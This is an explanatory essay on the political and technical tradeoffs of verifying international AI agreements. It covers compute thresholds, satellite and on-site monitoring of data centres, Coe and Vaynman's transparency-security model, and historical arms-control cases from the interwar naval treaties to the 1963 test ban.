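# Political tradeoffs in verifying international AI agreements

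## What would an AI agreement have to verify, and who holds the information?

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), states limit the AI systems they build or use, or agree to tell one another about them. Like arms-control treaties, these agreements raise the problem of verification, or how each party can check that the others are complying. Verification is technically difficult because computation leaves few outward signs. It is also politically difficult, since the evidence that would show whether a state is complying usually belongs to a company, an army or a spy agency with good reason to keep it private.

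### Basic terms

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. It includes monitoring, which is the collection of evidence, and the political judgement of what that evidence shows. The monitoring state checks the compliance of the monitored state, and under a reciprocal agreement each country is both.

Enforcement is separate from verification. Verification may establish that a state has cheated, but somebody still has to choose and impose a penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes the same division in nuclear non-proliferation. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mostly through the UN Security Council.

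Unilateral monitoring, such as satellite photography and espionage, needs nothing from the monitored state. Cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, declared records and installed devices, needs that state's permission. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century did not use cooperative monitoring, because governments thought it impossible to hide a fleet under construction. AI is harder to monitor unilaterally because a photograph of a data center does not show what the computers inside are doing.

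### A reference case

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control, describes a simple hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. It concerns training runs, the computations that create AI models, whose size researchers usually state as a total number of arithmetic operations. Neither country would carry out a training run above an agreed size without declaring it in advance and letting it be monitored. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, without limiting how large a model either could build.

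In Daley's version, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and other operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when it found a discrepancy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a similar model, in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large run, and the companies supplying the computing power check the notification before granting access.

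The agreed size matters a great deal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that name a figure. Their outright bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Three of the four begin monitoring or licensing at a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵.

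The monitoring state would need confidence that declared runs match their declarations, that no undeclared training is happening at known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough to carry out an undeclared run. This breakdown follows Baker and colleagues, who add that a regime is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered.

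### What an AI data centre contains

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialised for AI. The largest by computing capacity in its late-2026 list is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its capacity is equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity. The largest by power is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, about enough for a city the size of San Diego. The fifth largest by power is in Malaysia, so a purely bilateral agreement would have to rely on the goodwill of third countries for some very large sites.

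In an AI data center, the AI chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory, and fast networking lets thousands of chips work on one model at once. The building is surrounded by a substation, rows of backup generators and extensive cooling equipment. The most valuable contents are the files containing the training data, the code that turns the data into a model, and the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

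The three main inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing hardware ("compute"). Nearly every verification proposal concentrates on hardware, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and a state has no good way to show that it has not kept a copy. Restricting algorithms would also mean controlling the people who know them. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, plug in and cool, and they come from very few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them.

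Compute is still a proxy for capability, which is what governments worry about. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation during use, with no new training run to declare. Daley argues that compute is a workable measure for the near term and expects that negotiators would have to revise it.

### Sources of evidence

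Satellite photographs are the most developed source. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) explains how outsiders can use them to estimate a site's computing power. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to infer the computers' electrical power and then the probable number of chips. Epoch AI's error analysis suggests that about four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method also works on Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged one of the data centre's buildings operational partly because moving cooling fans had left coloured artefacts on the image.

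Satellite photographs also provide evidence that doesn't depend on what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee and found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and the activity visible on the ground. Its author concedes that such images cannot show the chips indoors. They also cannot show what the chips are computing, or for whom.

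States can obtain some of this information through espionage, using informants, hacking and intercepted communications. Harack and colleagues doubt that espionage could reliably and continuously reveal the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. Wasil and colleagues would supplement it with electricity, customs and banking data, and would treat a surge in chip imports beyond what the declared sites need as a warning sign.

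The remaining sources mostly require consent. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers to count hardware, read documents and question staff. Devices could do some of this work continuously. Security features built into chips could log what the chips run, and separate equipment could tap network cables or meter power. Baker and colleagues think the built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, while some of the separate equipment could be added to chips already in use. They expect a state could probably get round both kinds of device until engineers make substantial progress on problems such as checking that a chip matches its published design and making server enclosures tamper-proof.

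Business records can also provide evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of how to enforce export controls, proposes checking whether a firm's declared use of chips fits its line of business, and auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. It rates the first method as not invasive and the second as relatively invasive. Throughout the subject, the closer evidence comes to showing what the chips are doing, the more intrusive it is for the host to provide.

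People are another source of information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site in an interview. Whistleblower programmes also rely on what these people know, and need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and watches them closely.

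### Who holds the evidence, and why they might refuse

Two governments would sign the reference agreement, but much of the evidence would have to come from other organisations, each with its own secrets.

AI laboratories hold the most information, including model weights, training code and data, and the schedule of future runs. If a laboratory explains in detail how it trains a model, competitors can copy its methods, and if the weights leak, others can use the model itself. Cloud operators know how many chips each customer is using, and when. That would make them a valuable check on laboratories, which often rent the hardware they train models on. OpenAI, for example, uses chips that Oracle owns at a site in Abilene, Texas. But Epoch AI finds that the terms on which AI companies rent particular data centres are often secret, and an operator that gives its customers' usage data to a foreign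 inspectorate may lose those customers.

Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei hold the circuit designs. If a chip is to report on its own activity, the other side will want to confirm that the reporting function is accurate and contains no back door. This means examining some of the most closely guarded designs in industry because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

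Militaries know which computers serve defence and where they are. Disclosing a location lets an inspector go and count the chips, but it also helps an attacker. Intelligence agencies have reason to stay silent both because they run sensitive AI work of their own and because they hold much of what their government knows about the other side's compliance. If a government publicly accuses a rival on the basis of an intercepted message, the rival can learn which messages are being intercepted and stop sending them. Access good enough to prove compliance can also weaken the state that grants it, a problem scholars call the transparency-security tradeoff.

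### Proving a negative

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that no team on its territory is secretly training a model. Even if it opens every facility it has declared, other states will suspect that secret training could be happening at undeclared ones.

Harack and colleagues describe how verification practice deals with this. States declare their sites and activities, which gives inspectors specific claims to test, while the monitoring side looks separately for omissions. A finite input such as chips can also be counted, and each chip accounted for leaves less room for cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted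 for, which could fill a site on the scale of Colossus 2 if one owner held them all. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of sites covered 46 per cent of the world's installed AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

The remainder is harder to find at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, because its cooling plant looks odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their 10-megawatt figure rests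 on one open study that included very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

A hidden site matters more when the agreement sets a low threshold for computation. Epoch AI puts the full speed of one H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days, but a run of 10²⁷ would take about nineteen months. Real runs would take longer because they fall short of full speed. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police than a low one. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, which gives negotiators reason to set lower thresholds, and a cheat might also split one run among several small sites.

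Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative" and aims instead to detect the cheating that matters early enough to respond. How close two rival governments could get to that depends on what they will let each other see. Military and intelligence services want to protect their secrets from the other side's inspectors, and companies want to protect theirs from competitors. Governments also guard their sovereignty and dislike giving outsiders a say over buildings and machines on their soil. A state that expects to win the AI race may be unwilling to agree at all, however discreet the monitoring, if it does not want to give its rival any warning.

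## Why can monitoring itself prevent an agreement?

Two military rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete. A state that wants to prove its compliance can let in the other side's inspectors, who would catch any cheating if they had enough access. A full explanation must therefore also cover why states so often refuse that access.

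If monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance would also make the monitored state too easy to defeat, no version of the agreement will suit both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and they built a mathematical model to work out when it prevents an agreement.

### The model

State A monitors state B, which could build new weapons. They bargain over something both want, such as territory, worth a total of 1 in each period. Each period, A either proposes how to divide it or starts a conflict, which ends the bargaining. "Conflict" covers any costly action A might take to preserve its position, including an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up.

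If A proposes a division, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A rejection also leads to conflict. After accepting, B may secretly invest in weapons, at some cost and with some chance of success. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to bargain with its new strength. If it fails, A may notice the attempt, and B can try again in the next period.

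If state B opens up to monitoring by state A, A is more likely to notice a violation. But A also learns more about B's forces, which may improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in weapons, and A either tolerates this or fights. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to keep A from learning things that would help it in a conflict, not to hide the build-up, which A expects anyway. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and they think the United States misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in this way before the 2003 war.

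Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. If A detects an attempt to arm, A stops offering the larger share. In a closed deal, A relies on unilateral monitoring. In an open deal, B also accepts cooperative monitoring.

A closed deal works only if unilateral monitoring is good enough to deter B from cheating. B is more tempted to cheat when it can arm quickly and when the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power. For example, a total ban on nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons matter more when none are allowed.

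### Conditions for an open deal

An open deal has to meet two conditions. In simplified notation, they involve these quantities, with values for a worked example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of a payoff next period relative to one now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt | 0.3 without B's help |
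| W | B's value from conflict once armed | 8 |
| N | B's value if there is no deal | 4 |
| C | A's value from conflict while B is open | 4.5, plus whatever monitoring adds |
| P | B's value if A catches and punishes it | 4, minus whatever monitoring takes away |
| S | Total gain to both sides from keeping the deal | 1.5 |

The compliance condition ensures that B does not want to arm in secret while the monitoring continues:

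δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to make an attempt. An attempt succeeds with probability λ and, if it does, gives B a conflict value of W instead of P. B bears k now, while the gain comes one period later and is therefore discounted by δ.

The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S is the largest reward A could offer for compliance, because A would do better by ending the deal than by giving more. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The probability of losing it is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ).

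The security condition ensures that neither side would gain by openly walking out:

1 + δC − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the discounted total value of lasting peace, which is worth 1 in every period. The left-hand side starts with 1 for the current period, which A and B have already divided, and adds what each could get by leaving. A could start a conflict next period, using everything its monitoring had revealed, and get C. B could shut out the monitors and pay k to try to arm, which would leave it with W if the attempt succeeded and N if it failed. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both A and B in the deal.

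The compliance condition sets a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security condition sets a maximum, called the security requirement, because C rises as B opens up. An open deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

### A worked example

With δ at 0.9, lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without a deal, if A let B arm in peace, B could expect about 5.57 and would spend about 0.27 on weapons, leaving A with 4.16. A does better by fighting, which is worth 4.5 to A and 4 to B. A deal that avoided the conflict would therefore save 10 − 8.5 = 1.5.

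Unilateral monitoring detects a failed attempt 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, B's expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.51 × 1.5 ≈ 0.69, which is less than its expected gain of 0.27 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.98. B would cheat, so a closed deal fails. To deter B, unilateral monitoring would have to detect a failed attempt about 61 per cent of the time.

Suppose B now opens up, and take the chance of detection as the measure of its openness. The outcome depends on how much conflict value moves from B to A for each unit of extra openness:

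| Conflict value shifted per unit | Minimum openness | Maximum openness | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.57 | No |

At a shift of 0.5, the minimum openness needed for compliance rises slightly, to 0.66, because A could now get more by fighting and so has less to offer B as a reward. The security condition allows A's conflict value to rise to about 4.91. That value reaches only 4.85 even when detection is certain, so any openness from 0.66 to 1 works. At a shift of 1.5, compliance needs openness of at least 0.84, but A's conflict value passes 4.91 once openness exceeds 0.57, so no level of monitoring satisfies both sides. No agreement is possible once the shift exceeds about 0.97.

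In the case with no shift, where monitoring reveals nothing useful in a conflict, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain from cheating. Under perfect monitoring, A would immediately see any attempt by B to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore leaves neither side militarily worse off, and both save the cost of arming and fighting. The monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because B has a reward to lose if it is caught cheating.

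This result depends on A being able to react quickly. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so that B has little chance of success in any one of them. In the example that chance is 0.3, which is high enough that even certain detection would not deter B if its conflict value once armed were above about 9.4 instead of 8.

The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and monitor each other, with similar results. If the tradeoff is too severe for either state, no deal exists in which both allow monitoring.

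### What makes the tradeoff severe

A weapon is harder to monitor if it is small, quick to make or similar to a civilian product, because inspectors need to visit more places and look more closely. The damage from these inspections also depends on which other secrets are in those places, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe as colocation.

A ban on turning existing fissile material into nuclear weapons would require more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing the material, for the same chance of detection. Inspectors could check the production ban at reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, slow and few in number. Weapons work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so checking the weapons ban could require access to many military bases, where inspectors would be surrounded by unrelated military secrets.

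The tradeoff also varies between countries. A state with a free press and civilian-owned sites has fewer secrets left to reveal, but where the army owns the sites and also keeps the government in power, monitoring might expose corruption or dissent as well as weapons.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, distinguishes information that the monitoring state needs from collateral information that it collects incidentally. To check that military bases hold no banned weapons, the monitoring state has to know where the bases are, so any inspection procedure gives it a list of targets. Collateral information is easier to limit, provided the monitored state can control what the equipment collects and confirm afterwards what it did collect. This is easier with a fixed camera, which has a known resolution and line of sight, than with a human inspector, who can look around and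 whose memory nobody can check.

New monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Vaynman expects AI monitoring tools to have this effect, largely because governments would keep their algorithms secret, so the monitored state could not tell how much other governments were inferring from its data.

In principle, the two states could have a third party do the monitoring and report only whether each was complying. But both would have to trust the third party. A state might suspect it of covering up cheating, or suspect the other state of placing spies among the inspectors.

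### Evidence from between the world wars

The naval treaties that the great powers signed in Washington and London limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman argue that the tradeoff explains the difference.

Large warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Britain's Admiralty concluded in 1932 that nobody needed inspections to count ships or learn the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship that slightly exceeded its tonnage limit, but the Admiralty did not think small excesses mattered much.

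Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A country with conscription had trained men it could call up quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began.

Inspections could have solved this problem. Allied supervisors had monitored Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who favoured strict treatment of Germany, admitted that it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspections of its own forces. The Admiralty said that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how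 little the promise was worth. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

This is good evidence for the theory because the same governments negotiated over ships, armies and aircraft in the same years, so general hostility or distrust cannot explain why they succeeded only with ships. The naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for more than a decade, although the powers continued to arm in other ways.

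### Evidence from the Cold War

The tradeoff came up early in the Cold War. In a 1951 report, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but American disclosures more damaging. Comparing what each side would gain, they expected the Soviet Union to learn a great deal about American atomic research, while the United States would benefit more from general information about a closed society.

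Coe and Vaynman test their theory on two pairs of negotiations, each a failure followed by a success. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of bombers, missile defences and medium- and long-range missiles on each side, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past missile defences. But without inspections the officials saw no way to assess Soviet compliance, and the proposal failed.

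Satellite photography then improved, and in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) the United States dropped its demand for inspections. The two sides reached agreement in 1972, beginning a series of US–Russian nuclear agreements that, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, may have ended with the New START treaty. In SALT I, negotiators limited missile silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves, because satellites could count launchers but could not reliably count missiles.

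The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) concerned land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. Soviet negotiators objected that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American officials also turned against the idea once they considered what Soviet inspectors might see in US factories. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal plant to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

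In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States suggested monitoring the exit of a single Soviet missile factory. The factory made the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages but different second stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage without anyone opening the missile's container. It showed which missile was leaving the factory but revealed little about the SS-25. The Soviet side still watched the scanner closely, and later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

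Soviet leaders also reconsidered what they would lose by allowing inspections. In August 1986 Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, opposed inspections of conventional forces in Europe because they would reveal how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political members of the Politburo outvoted him. The INF Treaty followed in 1987, with short-notice inspections and permanent monitoring of one factory on each side.

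In both pairs, factors other than monitoring also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have preserved the gap. By 1972 it had caught up, which gave it another reason to sign. Between the two rounds of INF talks, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted better relations with the West. The INF case is still more persuasive, because negotiators changed specific parts of the inspections to protect secrets and argued about those details until the last weeks of the talks.

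### Rival explanations and weak points

Many accounts of arms control put more weight on domestic politics. Miller's *Politics over Promise* discusses domestic impediments to arms control in light of a decade of failure to significantly limit strategic nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman reply in their appendix that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much cheating would matter. Without the tradeoff, the two countries could have adopted whatever monitoring the most sceptical group demanded.

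This reply works only if the sceptics were sincere. Opponents of a treaty can also demand monitoring that they expect the other side to refuse, a tactic Nancy Gallagher describes in her history of nuclear verification. Similarly, according to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and take the blame. A government's public position on inspections is therefore a poor guide to how severe it thinks the tradeoff is. Internal documents are better evidence, but few Soviet ones are available. Akhromeev's objection also suggests that some of the secrets protected the army's reputation more than the country's security.

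Another explanation is that governments use arms control to get ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan, and that Germany and Japan later sought their own advantage by cheating. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and a treaty can formalize that superiority, as the naval ratio did. But this requires the two sides to agree roughly on who would win an unrestricted race. In the model, both sides know everything except whether B is secretly arming, so they agree on this. If each expected to win, each would demand the larger share, and they might reach no deal even if monitoring were harmless.

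Maurer also describes the 1922 Washington treaty as an attempt to favour defence over attack in the Pacific. Coe and Vaynman searched records of the conferences and of internal British and American discussions, and found little sign that this motive determined which weapons the powers limited. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The model also leaves out false alarms, since A never receives a signal of cheating when B has complied. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, but that a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. This omission is significant for any banned activity that looks much like a permitted one.

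The choice of cases limits how far the findings generalize. Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War for their variety, and point out that these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending the tradeoff caused. For the Cold War, they examined selected pairs of talks instead of every possible agreement, so the evidence that the tradeoff can block a deal is stronger than the evidence that it usually does.

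### Applying the model to AI

In the reference agreement between the United States and China, the equivalent of secret arming is an undeclared training run above the agreed size.

The value of a successful secret run (W) is very uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even AI able to match people at most tasks would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, so a state with a large lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Daley allows that a lead could become lasting and decisive.

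Governments will act on what they believe about monitoring and about each other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours international arms control on AI partly "because Beijing intends to cheat". An American government that shared this view would insist on very intrusive monitoring.

Because the reference agreement caps nothing, a country that cheats gains only secrecy, which reduces the temptation to cheat. But the benefits of the deal (S) are also smaller than those of a cap, because both countries keep paying for the race. They mainly save the cost of being surprised and having to catch up in an emergency.

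Speed (λ) is a serious difficulty because a large cluster could finish a run just above a low threshold within days, whereas a battleship took years to build. Daley warns that if monitors detect a run only after the state has trained and copied the model, it is too late for them to give warning. Frequent reports and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity would help by giving a cheat less time. The cost of an attempt (k) is unlikely to deter anyone who already owns the chips for ordinary business, because an attempt would mainly use electricity and delay other work.

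Satellites cannot show what chips are computing, so unilateral detection (τ before B opens up) is poor, and a closed deal on training runs looks unlikely. As in SALT I, negotiators could instead limit something that satellites can see, such as the number or power supply of very large data centres. These are cruder measures of AI capability than the size of a training run, and limiting them would restrict a great deal of harmless computing.

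The most severe problem is probably that monitoring reveals militarily valuable information (the rise in C). AI clusters are a clear case of colocation, since the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley expects that monitors checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Partnerships between AI companies and military contractors increase the overlap between civilian and military use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's with Meta.

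The burden would also differ between the United States and China. Private companies own many American AI data centres, and the American press reports on them freely. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this should make the military side of the tradeoff less severe for the United States than for China, whose government controls more of what outsiders can learn. American companies would still have reason to object, since they could lose money if a competitor learned their methods. Coe and Vaynman's model includes only gains and losses in a conflict between states, so it leaves out this commercial risk and probably underestimates American resistance.

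In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe conclude that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that states could accept inspections of nuclear power plants because the plants revealed little about conventional military strength. Verifying limits on AI models would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, and they think the harm to states' security would inevitably outweigh the benefits.

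That conclusion seems too strong for the reference agreement. Inspectors would need to know how much computation a run used, which requires much less information than judging what the model can do. How severe the tradeoff is also depends on the monitoring method, as the INF negotiators found when they replaced inspections anywhere with a scanner at a factory gate. Nobody has yet shown that an equivalent for AI data centres would work against a determined state, and Daley describes the possibility as conjecture.

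## How much certainty is enough, and who decides?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state would rather comply than cheat once openness exceeds an exact minimum. Real negotiators have no such number and only a rough idea of what their instruments can detect, so they have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate.

No verification regime can eliminate that risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a guide for members of the US Congress, calls the final judgement of compliance "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty wording is sometimes unclear and some data will stay ambiguous however long analysts study it.

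### The 1963 test-ban dispute

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how anyone would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

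The three governments then spent years arguing about the number of inspections. The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 a year, meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred a year. By the end of 1962 the Kennedy administration thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials disagreed among themselves about how many they needed. In early 1963, Daley writes, the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three.

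A rough calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. If ten of the hundred suspicious events in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, 20 inspections would give them a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site. Seven inspections would give them a 53 per cent chance, and three a 27 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better if they picked the most suspicious events, and worse if they sometimes visited a test site and found nothing. Seismologists could not say whether a 53 per cent chance was good enough.

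How much certainty was enough depended on what a government feared most. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, accepted that some tests might go undetected but thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, and their opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

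The American request for seven inspections and the Soviet offer of three were close enough that some observers thought the argument was nearly over. A March 1963 commentary in The Harvard Crimson pointed out that with these numbers the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections, and the Soviet Union had tacitly admitted that a few would not hurt it. But the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and neither side closed the gap.

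In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed underground tests, which they could not agree how to check. Allowing these was a concession for both sides. James Goodby explains in a paper for the Hoover Institution that Moscow expected the United States and Britain to be better at testing underground, and that other countries could still develop nuclear weapons that way. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but add that it made underground testing routine and so helped the arms race continue.

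### How opponents and supporters used the uncertainty

During the talks the physicist Albert Latter calculated, at the request of the weapons scientist Edward Teller, that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect, known as cavity decoupling, was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the local geology, the cost of digging the cavity, and whether the digging or leaking gas would reveal the test. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the talks, writes that opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what a state would suffer if caught.

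Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, gives two reasons why verification negotiations fail. First, the superpowers used adversarial verification, in which each side checks the other itself. This adds to the temptation to cheat and to spy, so a stable arrangement is hard to design even when both sides want one. Second, opponents of arms control deliberately make the design problems worse. In her account, the two sides agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want a treaty and think workable monitoring will not cost too much.

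The second reason is hard to prove in any single case, but sometimes the record is clear. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I. Smith wrote that President Nixon had told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse inspection.

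Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Soon after the 1958 Geneva conference, new American data suggested that the scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that the data were misleading, but for some time the data made a ban look much less verifiable than it was.

The argument about cavities also continued after the Cold War. By then governments had negotiated a comprehensive test ban, which has a network of about 300 sensor stations, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Opponents raised cavity decoupling again in the US Senate in 1999, and the Senate rejected the treaty. Instruments had improved over forty years, which reduced the uncertainty but did not settle how much of it senators should accept.

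### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The United States has used two official standards for verification, "adequate" and "effective". Nixon told the SALT delegation to seek limits that were adequately verifiable, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US arms control agency. SIPRI reports that the House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

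The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered verification adequate if the United States would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that this standard put a cheat in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to go unnoticed would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for the United States to respond.

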